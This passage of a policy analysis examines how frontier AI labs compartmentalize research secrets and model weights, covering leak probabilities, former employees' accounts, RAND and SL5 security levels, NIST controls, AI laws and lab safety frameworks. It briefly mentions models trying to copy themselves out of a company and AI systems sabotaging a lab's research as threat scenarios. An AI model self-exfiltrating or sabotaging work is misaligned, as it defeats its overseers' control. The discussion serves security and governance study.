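Suppose each employee independently has a 1-in-200 chance of leaking what they know in a given year. Without compartments, the chance of at least one leaker is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%, which is close to Amodei's guarantee, and that person could reveal all ten secrets. With compartments, 20 people know each secret, so the chance that a given secret gets out is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. The chance that at least one of the five senior researchers leaks is about 2.5%. But the chance that at least one of the 155 people leaks something is still about 54%, so the lab will probably have a leak within two years.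 The main benefit of the compartments is that most leakers can reveal only one secret.

Unlike the leakers in this calculation, spies choose their targets. A foreign intelligence service that learned the names of the five senior researchers would concentrate on them, so the lab would have to protect those five much more carefully than everyone else.

The gain also disappears if everyone can access the secrets, for example because each team writes up its results in a document store open to the whole company. All 1,000 employees can then read about all ten secrets, so the number of pairs returns to 10,000 even though the lab has not cleared anyone new. If only three of the ten teams do this, there are 3 × 1,000 + 7 × 20 = 3,140 pairs, and every employee can again leak something.

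Patel interviewed Amodei again in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) and remarked that an AI can read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes. That weakens a lab's hope that most employees will never find a given document.

### French-Owen on working at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, worked at the company from May 2024 until about the end of June 2025. He published *Reflections on OpenAI* on calv.info three weeks after leaving, and Willison (2025) linked to it on 15 July. He was there for the last months of the o1 project and most of the period that the Financial Times described, so his essay is a useful check on the newspaper's report.

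French-Owen's account contains only a few sentences of direct evidence on secrecy. He calls OpenAI "a very secretive place" and writes that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He also mentions "a handful of slack workspaces with various permissions" and says the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely.

French-Owen's remark about not telling anyone comes right after a passage on press attention and strangers' opinions of OpenAI, so he probably meant people outside the company. The workspaces are better evidence of compartmentalization, since different permissions presumably meant that some employees could not read everything. But a handful of workspaces divides a company of 3,000 people only coarsely. They might have separated research from sales, or employees from contractors, and French-Owen doesn't say who could enter which. He singles out only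 financial information for extra protection.

Gizmodo wrote that information at OpenAI was "strictly compartmentalized" in workspaces with "layered permissions". Both phrases go beyond what French-Owen wrote. Anyone who cites the article as a former employee's confirmation of the tents is citing Gizmodo's paraphrase.

Other details in the essay suggest a fairly open company, at least on the product side. Almost all communication ran through Slack, and most of the code was in a giant monorepo, although French-Owen doesn't say whether every engineer could read all of it. When the Codex team needed help to meet its launch date, two experienced ChatGPT engineers joined the next day, so either Codex wasn't a closed project or OpenAI could clear people within a day.

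French-Owen also describes a lot of duplicated work, including three or four competing Codex prototypes and about half a dozen code libraries that did similar jobs. He attributes it to a culture in which people start projects without asking permission and no central committee plans the code. Strict compartments would also cause duplication, because teams wouldn't know what others had built, but he knew about the rival prototypes, which suggests that their makers weren't hiding them from him.

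According to French-Owen, the best research managers connect many separate research efforts and combine them in a larger training run. These managers would be very hard to compartmentalize because their job requires knowing many secrets at once. They correspond to the five senior researchers in the worked example, and a lab that relies on them heavily may have more than five.

French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff, so some of his colleagues must have known things he didn't, and someone was talking to reporters. The news may have been mostly about business and product launches, which many companies keep from their own employees even if they have no system for protecting research methods.

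None of this contradicts the Financial Times. French-Owen does not mention tents, but an engineer on a product team might never have dealt with one, and he said at the start of the essay that it would contain no trade secrets. He left on good terms and was open to returning, so he had little reason to exaggerate the company's faults and some reason to be discreet. He also calls his experience "my little window" into a big company. At most, his silence suggests that tents were not part of everyday life for everyone at OpenAI.

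### Aschenbrenner's criticism of the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AI would soon determine the balance of power between countries and that the labs were protecting the technology very badly.

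Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the security chapter of Situational Awareness that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks or separation between teams. He also wrote that researchers talked too freely at San Francisco parties and that a Chinese lab could hire someone who had all the secrets in their head.

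He thought the labs could fix this. He estimated that probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, even if more need the general idea. A lab could vet those people, separate them from the rest and monitor them closely. His model was quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical methods to trade securities. People had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out such a firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets.

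Aschenbrenner also argued that competition had kept the labs from tightening security. If tighter security slows research by 10%, a lab that adopts it alone falls behind its rivals, but if every American lab adopts it, the country advances at 90% speed and keeps what it discovers. He considered that much better than moving at full speed and having everything stolen. His argument depends on theft otherwise being nearly total. If thieves would get only a small part of the research, or couldn't make good use of it, the 10% slowdown might not be worth it.

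Aschenbrenner's claim that there was basically no separation is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had told Patel ten months earlier. Of these labs, Aschenbrenner had worked only at OpenAI, so Amodei is the better source on Anthropic, unless the new rule there had changed very little in practice. Aschenbrenner's description of OpenAI doesn't conflict with later reports of tents, because he left in April 2024 and Maginative dates the company's first changes to that summer. He may have accurately described OpenAI just before it tightened its rules, but he left too early to say how well those rules have worked.

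Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the essay's claims. He launched a hedge fund that invests in AI at about the same time as the essay, and readers who believed that AI secrets were as valuable as he claimed were also more likely to believe in the fund. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into ...*, puts the fund's size in October 2025 at more than $1.5 billion. But he had complained about security inside OpenAI before the fund existed, and he told Patel that he had turned down nearly $1 million in OpenAI equity because accepting it meant signing a non-disclosure agreement.

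Goldman also reports a dispute over whether Aschenbrenner, a critic of loose talk, disclosed company information himself. Several researchers said that at a party he told the head of another AI company how many AI chips OpenAI had, and two people said they overheard it. Both men denied the exchange through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that it had nothing to do with Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

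### Two accounts of the dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo published the first report, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Citing one person with knowledge of the situation, they wrote that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, and that it wasn't clear what information.

Aschenbrenner told Patel in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's protection of its weights and algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient" against foreign actors. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a major security incident a few weeks later, and that OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning.

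By his account, the alleged leak involved a different document, a set of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said this was normal at OpenAI at the time and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He considered that timetable public because OpenAI had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment. He also said the company told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

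OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story. She also disagreed with many of his later claims. OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment when Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* covered his account in June.

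Aschenbrenner's and OpenAI's accounts may be slightly closer than they sound. When Patel pressed him, Aschenbrenner said that the leak allegation was one matter, and that he was fired rather than warned again because of the earlier warning. OpenAI could have counted that warning against him and still maintain that his opinions about security played no part. Outsiders would need to see the company's records to settle the question.

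Retellings have also confused the security incident linked to the memo. Morris (2024) writes in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that a hacker's break-in in early 2023 led Aschenbrenner to write to the board. But in a passage of her statement quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with that break-in and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. He places his incident a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked there. Unless one of them has the dates wrong, these were two different events. A correction to Patel's transcript supports this by noting that an item previously linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. Nobody seems to have publicly identified the second incident.

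Morris, citing The Information, also writes that the alleged leak went to journalists, whereas Aschenbrenner mentions only the three researchers. In both accounts, OpenAI dismissed him for what he told outsiders, but Aschenbrenner's also includes one detail about the company's internal controls. He says he shared the document from his OpenAI account, and the company found it more than six months later when it went through his files. If so, OpenAI could trace in 2024 what an employee had sent out in 2023, but it had not stopped him from sending it or noticed at the time.

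## What security standards and laws ask for

Aschenbrenner called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient", and OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims. Judging such a dispute requires a shared idea of sufficient security. Security standards offer one, along with terms precise enough to compare labs, and laws set a minimum for some companies. Standards and laws are not evidence of what happens inside a particular lab.

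### RAND's levels for model weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop and lists the minimum measures for each level. Most of the later work builds on this scale. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the report, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added parallel levels for algorithmic secrets, ISL1 to ISL5, which are meant to stop the same five attackers.

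| Level | Attacker | Access to weights | Division of algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Relevant groups of employees | No compartments |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Informal need-to-know |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | At most 100, 50 or 20 people, depending on the kind of access | Documented compartments with codewords and access lists |
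| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | No one person or pair can physically reach the storage without further approval | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone | Separate staff and facilities for the most sensitive compartments |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The scale first includes insider threats at SL3, although Nevo and colleagues call insiders "one of the biggest risks" for a system at SL2. A lab could therefore meet SL2 and still have little protection against a dishonest employee.

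At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and copying the full weights requires several approvals, including one from a senior executive. The lab also checks every employee's background and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It gives outside testers employee credentials to find out how far an insider could get. These tests would produce evidence about compartments that outsiders lack.

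The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that they cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a sharp cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A lab that gave 150 people access would miss the SL3 benchmark, but some of the experts who helped write it might not consider that lab insecure.

The 2024 levels protect algorithmic secrets only incidentally. Nevo and colleagues left the security of model designs, training data and source code out of scope, partly because an engineer can remember a design and many more people need to know it. Some of their general measures still help, since even at SL1 a lab restricts its codebase to relevant groups of employees and applies least privilege. But the roles at that level are as broad as "engineering", so a lab could let every engineer read its training code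 and still comply.

Protections for weights carry over poorly to methods, as one SL3 measure illustrates. Nevo and colleagues suggest storing the weights on a server that releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. But 400 kilobytes of plain text is roughly 65,000 words, so a researcher with a written training recipe on the same server could send all of it out within an hour.

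### The scale for algorithmic secrets

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization "the central organizing principle" for protecting methods. At ISL2, managers maintain it by sharing sensitive research only with people who need it and expecting a reason for any wider sharing. Formal compartments begin at ISL3, where software enforces the access lists and records what passes between compartments.

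The higher levels change what happens when Dr. Chen, the data researcher in RAND's invented lab, asks about another team's training recipe. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe's compartment, ALPINE, writes her a summary without the techniques. The monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between the two compartments before. At ISL4, two ALPINE members must approve the transfer. Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her as the recipient, and the operating system tracks any document she writes from it.

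At ISL5, getting one fact about training data takes at least six people. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, so she sends her question to an administrative office whose staff may handle requests but not read technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people carry it on a removable drive to a handover point.

ISL5 also includes the rule "no cross-compartment personnel for top compartments". This rule would make work very hard for the research managers French-Owen described at OpenAI, who combine many separate research efforts into one training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise labs to organise work so that few people need access to more than one compartment, but someone would still have to combine the work.

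At ISL5, staff also need clearance from a single national system, such as the American one, and the lab does not routinely share the protected methods with foreign nationals. A lab that recruits internationally would have to move many researchers off its most valuable work. The lab might also require staff to live on or next to the site.

On this scale, Amodei's 2023 account of telling people about a compute multiplier only if they need to know fits ISL2. OpenAI's tents, with their codenames and cleared groups, resemble ISL3, though the press reports don't mention separate non-disclosure agreements for each tent or monitoring of what passes between them. Offline computers and fingerprint locks on sensitive rooms belong to ISL4. To reach that level, OpenAI would also need everything from the lower levels and the rest of ISL4, including separate encryption keys for each compartment.

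A lab can also aim for different levels for its weights and its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. An announcement that a lab meets "SL4" is therefore unclear unless it specifies what the lab protects at that level.

The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that protecting methods requires compartments, but disagreed on whether the strictest measures are worth their cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or good value. The levels summarise expert judgement, and nobody has measured how much theft each one prevents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods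 a lab should keep secret.

### The attempt to define SL5

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. The task force's technical working groups include one on personnel security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

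*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, aims to protect model weights and also "AI research and software that could enable adversaries to develop comparable capabilities", which includes algorithmic secrets. But it isolates the weights most strictly. Systems that use them directly sit in isolated enclaves, while AI-run research experiments take place in a larger offline network around the enclaves. A thief might therefore face fewer internal barriers to stealing a method than to stealing a model.

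Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each level. They allow only staff with SenL-5 (Custodial) clearance to enter Red Zones, the shielded areas that contain the network, without an escort. Everyone else, including people at SenL-4, needs a continuous escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. For operations on weights, "at least one SenL-5 custodian must participate in dual authorization".

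These clauses are mainly about clearance rather than need-to-know. Clearance means that an organisation trusts someone with information of a certain sensitivity, whether or not their current work requires it. The NIST rule behind the Red Zone clause lets an organisation choose clearance, formal authorization or need for access as the condition for entering alone, and Thiergart and colleagues chose clearance. They also call for "intensive monitoring of compartmented system interactions" at SenL-5, so they evidently expect compartments inside the network, but they leave the detailed definitions of the tiers to a separate document.

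*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also blurs need-to-know with clearance. It urges labs to apply need-to-know rigorously, but explains the principle with the sentence "Individuals' clearance levels should match or exceed the sensitivity of information they access." A lab could satisfy that sentence by giving every researcher the highest clearance and letting them all read everything. The agenda also proposes designing clearance-like systems for labs outside the government's classified programmes, apparently on the view that such systems still needed work in mid-2026.

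It is unclear whether a company can vet its own staff well enough to stop a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues describe their tiers as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they list whether labs will need the government's help as an open question. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme and also includes personnel security among the needs.

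The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, as well as Google DeepMind's former security chief, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. Thiergart's team is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to her biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The labs are therefore taking an interest in SL5, but a mock data centre doesn't restrict what anyone at a real lab can read.

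### The NIST controls behind the standards

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. US federal agencies have to use the catalogue, but it is generally optional for private companies. Several of the catalogue's controls together cover most of what a compartment needs.

The least-privilege control, AC-6, has an optional addition that requires the organisation to review people's privileges periodically and remove any they no longer need. That would address early employees keeping access to secrets after changing jobs. A related control, AC-5, separates duties so that, for example, the engineer who requests access to a file does not also approve it.

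Another control, AC-4, governs where information may travel, regardless of who has permission to read it. In RAND's example, least privilege would stop Dr. Chen from opening ALPINE's files, while a flow rule would stop an ALPINE member from copying them into Dr. Chen's team folder. A lab that used only least privilege would depend on every cleared employee never to save a file in the wrong place. Thiergart and colleagues instead apply AC-4 to malicious data coming in from outside, so a lab would have to add its own rules for flows between teams.

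NIST's catalogue of security controls leaves many of the important choices to the organisation. A lab that says it follows it might have divided its research into thirty compartments or into two. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to see what the lab chose, such as which actions require a second approval and how often managers review access.

The catalogue also describes insider-threat programmes, which combine computer monitoring with personnel records. NIST includes the records on the grounds that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. It warns that using them raises serious privacy concerns and advises involving lawyers. Another risk at an AI lab is that an employee who keeps complaining about safety could look much like a disgruntled one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards.

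In July 2024, NIST published SP 800-218A, a profile for developing generative AI securely. It extends least privilege to weights and other parts of a model, including training pipelines and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This covers some of the places where algorithmic secrets are stored, but not what researchers remember. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of a broader cybersecurity profile for AI. Both documents are voluntary.

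RAND's SL3 also includes SP 800-171, NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. A defence contract can bind a lab to these rules, but they protect the government's information, so they would not require OpenAI to keep one research team's methods from another.

### European, Californian and New York law

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

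The Code's detailed access rules cover unreleased model parameters, which include the weights. Signatories limit who can access them and review that access at least every six months. The Code names insider threats and calls for background checks on people who could obtain the parameters. It also treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, as Thiergart and colleagues do. Some of its general network protections would help keep research methods from outsiders, but it does not require a lab to compartmentalize research among its staff.

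Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and publish a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave details out of the summary that would weaken security or reveal sensitive commercial information, so the regulator may learn much more about a lab's internal access rules than the public does.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The security clause covers only weights, so a company could comply without mentioning whether its researchers can read each other's methods.

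Companies may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe in general terms what they removed and keep the full version for five years. Readers may therefore learn that an access rule exists but not what it is.

SB 53 also bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop employees who assess certain serious risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or federal authorities. A non-disclosure agreement for one compartment could still forbid such an employee from describing a training recipe to colleagues outside it, but not from making a protected report.

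New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version required large developers to write and publish, with redactions, a document describing their protections against unauthorized access to frontier models, including access by sophisticated attackers. Its security clause did not mention insiders or research methods. Before signing the bill in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, whose security clause names internal parties but covers only model weights.

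It makes sense for public safety laws to emphasize weights, because a thief can use a stolen model immediately and remove its safeguards. The laws largely leave the protection of algorithmic secrets to each company's judgement. The frameworks that labs publish to comply with these laws are therefore more likely to describe protection for weights than rules about which researchers may know a training method.

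### The White House accord

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

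"Internal controls" could refer to restrictions on what staff can read, but companies also use the term for financial checks, product testing and approval procedures. These summaries of the accord do not link the term to weights, algorithmic secrets or insiders, or specify what a company must publish about its controls. The accord is weak evidence even of what the signatories have promised about compartmentalization.

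The audits could still produce useful evidence if they covered employees' access to research, because auditors could compare a lab's access lists with what its staff can actually open.

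## What the labs' safety frameworks promise

The laws mostly leave each lab to decide how to protect its research methods. The labs have written some of those decisions into safety frameworks. In these documents, a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do when a model has one, which normally includes tightening security.

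Unlike the reports of OpenAI's tents, the frameworks are first-hand and dated, and anyone can compare one version with the next. But they mostly describe intentions, and how firm those are depends on the wording. A company that writes "will" is committed until it publishes a new version, while one that writes "may" or "might" is putting off the decision. A recommendation to the whole industry doesn't commit any company, including the one that makes it.

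OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties. Anthropic (2023) issued the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, when the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4. Anthropic's web page recording these changes (Anthropic, 2026) also includes a security plan from October 2024. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and new versions in February and September 2025.

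| Framework | Limit on staff access | What it protects | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A list of named people, with strict approvals | Algorithmic secrets and weights | "Might require", once a model is high-risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Job function and need-to-know | Systems and data | "Will require" for highly capable models; extra approvals "may" apply |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Authorized staff, with multi-party approval | Weights | Described as current practice |
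| Anthropic, September 2023 | Need-to-know | Training techniques and settings | "Will", before training more dangerous models |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Clearance levels and tiered compartments | Sensitive assets, including training techniques | Non-binding plan |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Compartments, controls "and/or" monitoring | Models, against misuse and sabotage | Recommendation to the industry |
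| Anthropic, July 2026 | At least 200 employees see the full text | Reports on the risks of its models | "Will" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | At stricter levels, no one outside the core research team reaches weights alone | Weights | A first scheme, to be running by early 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | RAND levels SL2 to SL4 | Weights | "Recommend" |

### OpenAI's list of names

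In 2023 OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. It promised to harden its security against theft if a model reached, or looked likely to reach, "high" in any area before OpenAI added safeguards. It did not commit to a particular method, but wrote that hardening "might require" more compartmentalization, including "immediately restricting access to a limited nameset of people" and limits on "critical know-how such as algorithmic secrets or model weights". Neither of its later frameworks mentions algorithmic secrets.

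Limiting access to a list of named people is stricter than granting it by job. Suppose a lab lets all 300 of its research engineers read the training code. Under a job-based rule, all 300 keep their access when the lab develops a dangerous model. With a list, a manager has to decide who needs access, perhaps 40 of them, and the other 260 lose it that day. This works fairly well for weights but much less well for methods, since the 260 can remember what they read the week before. To keep a method within a small group, a lab would have to draw up the list before the project started, as OpenAI reportedly did with o1.

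The 2023 document also offers a small piece of evidence that OpenAI's research was already compartmentalized. OpenAI promised to let staff see the framework's reports and decisions, "with redactions as needed given internal compartmentalization of research work", which treats the divisions as an existing constraint on the reports. A promise to share information with staff is an unlikely place to boast about security, so the remark is more credible than a line in a press statement.

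This clause casts doubt on Aschenbrenner's claim that the labs had basically no separation between teams, because he worked at OpenAI when it published the clause. The clause and the claim can both be roughly right if OpenAI had closed off a few projects and left the rest of its research open. Q*, which the press had named a month earlier, is an obvious candidate for a closed project. The clause also suggests that the changes Maginative dates to the summer of 2024 tightened an existing practice. It doesn't specify how many projects were closed or who had access to them.

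In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) mentioned the secrets again. It wrote that it was "implementing strict access controls", along with penetration tests and a bug bounty programme, to protect training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets". The present tense makes this a stronger claim than the "might" of 2023. But the clause doesn't describe the controls, and it appears in a document that OpenAI prepared for an international summit, where it had every reason to look responsible.

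### What survived in OpenAI's later versions

Two months later, the second Preparedness Framework replaced the list of names with a more general rule. For models with "High" capability, OpenAI "will require" that access to systems and data depend on job function, need-to-know and operational requirements. Staff must log in with strong authentication, the company must regularly review who has access, and further approvals "may" be necessary.

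OpenAI thus turned a possible measure into a required one, but made it vaguer. "Systems and data" could include every training recipe in the company. A strict security team could use the rule to justify tents, while a relaxed one could decide that every researcher's job function covers all research. The framework's log of twelve key changes doesn't mention the named list or algorithmic secrets, so it gives no reason for dropping them.

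The appendix that contains the rule is a little unclear about what is binding. OpenAI introduces the contents as illustrative and not a definitive list, but begins the part on security with practices it "will require". The natural reading is that the security practices bind the company and the safeguards elsewhere in the appendix are examples, but a company that wanted more flexibility could argue that the security practices are only examples too.

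OpenAI has treated some of its models as High in biology since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, so by its own policy need-to-know restrictions should already apply to them. OpenAI had not yet worked out what security would be enough for the next rating, "Critical", and promised to halt further development of such a model until it had.

The second version also changed what staff may read about safety decisions. In 2023, the reports were to be visible inside OpenAI, apart from redactions. Under the 2025 version, employees no longer see the reports by default but may "request and receive a summary" of test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information.

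The *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53 and as its public summary under the EU's code of practice. Like those rules, it is mostly about model weights. OpenAI names model weights, training data and customer data as examples of its critical assets. It protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs and multi-party approval, and only authorized staff can access the models' parameters through internal tools. The framework lists four measures against insider threats: screening, training, monitoring for unusual activity, and isolated environments where models run with restricted outgoing connections. None of these prevents a cleared researcher who follows the rules from reading another team's methods.

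OpenAI describes these lists as incomplete and says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 need-to-know rule still stands. However, that framework is voluntary, and the document OpenAI wrote to satisfy regulators contains no comparable rule about research.

### Anthropic's promise about training methods

Anthropic made the first and clearest promise about methods. Its 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3, which is different from RAND's SL3, was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic said that before training an ASL-3 model, it would limit access to training techniques and hyperparameters to people who needed to know them.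 Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before a training run, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the model.

Anthropic said the rule was meant to keep dangerous models from spreading and to avoid empowering "bad actors", though a commercial motive would lead to the same rule. Unusually, Anthropic also reported its progress. It had begun to classify its proprietary data, but "full compartmentalization of code access remains a goal prior to ASL-3".

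In August 2023, Amodei told Patel about Anthropic's need-to-know rule but didn't say whether it covered code. Anthropic's policy shows that the code was not yet fully compartmentalized that September, so secrecy probably depended in part on colleagues not telling each other things, or not looking. The admission is easy to believe because it didn't make Anthropic look good.

Anthropic set separate rules for model weights. It had already promised to limit access to staff whose jobs required it. For ASL-3 it added indirect access through managed interfaces, multi-party controls against insiders, and an internal team to look for ways an insider could do damage. It aimed to make attackers without state backing unlikely to steal the weights, and to ensure that states could do so only at significant expense. This aim did not cover about ten non-state groups with resources like a state's.

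The second version, in October 2024, replaced most of these specific measures with a required outcome, which Anthropic said would let it adapt its safeguards more flexibly. Anthropic put the measures into a separate plan on its website and called the plan "non-binding". The plan was more detailed than the old promise, with several clearance levels, role-specific permissions, and "multi-tier compartmentalization controls" that depended on the type of asset. It again named training techniques and hyperparameters. It also included monitoring access to valuable intellectual property and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

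Anthropic's description of the compartments improved, but its commitment to build them weakened. It wrote that many of the plan's measures were already in place without saying which, so readers can't tell whether it had finished dividing the code. The 2023 wording was no longer in force when Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so it could have missed its original goal without breaking its policy.

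### Which insiders count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined the ASL-3 outcome as being "highly protected" against non-state attackers who try to steal model weights. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made this standard less demanding by excluding more types of attackers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders with no state behind them.

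An engineer who copies a weights file onto a disk out of spite would still count, but one who understands the monitoring, has legitimate server access and plans the theft over several months probably would not, even if the buyer is an ordinary competitor.

Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's change log. In the weapons scenario that ASL-3 addresses, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards on almost any subject, than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much. In its other scenario, AI systems do much of the company's research, and the main worry was that the systems themselves would sabotage the work.

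The first argument is reasonable if a thief sells the weights to one buyer and wants to keep them valuable. It is weaker if the thief posts them online, since a single employee could then give everyone an unguarded model. Both arguments are about catastrophes, so they give Anthropic no reason to worry less about an insider who sells its methods to a competitor, and Anthropic doesn't claim in the change log that they do.

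The change was criticised more for its timing than for its reasoning. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May, eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had quietly lowered a requirement just before it had to meet it. He understood the new exclusion to cover any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which he thought might be a large share of the staff, whereas Anthropic had referred to a "relatively small number". Neither gave a figure. If 30 people have that kind of access, the exclusion is narrow and the weights are in something like a compartment, but if 800 do, the policy exempts most of the people who could steal them.

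Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, made a different charge there in November 2025, arguing that Anthropic was probably not meeting even the revised standard. Customers can use Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights have to be on those companies' machines and are no safer than the least secure of the three. Under its policy, Anthropic was still supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams, among other attackers. Habryka doubted that it could withstand such a team at a company that physically controlled the hardware.

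Jason Clinton, one of Anthropic's senior security executives, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it ran its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partners.

Much of this dispute depends on what "insider" means. If it includes a cloud company's engineers, the May 2025 change had already excluded the skilled ones, and most of Habryka's charge fails. If it means only Anthropic's own staff, those engineers are outsiders with excellent access, and the charge is serious. On either reading, a theft ordered by the cloud company's leadership would be hard to call an insider attack, though the company would be risking its whole cloud business. Outside readers can't settle the question from what either man wrote, because Habryka reasoned from how data centres work without having seen Anthropic's controls, and Clinton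 knew the controls but published no test of them.

Both controversies concern weights, so they are indirect evidence about research secrets at best.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

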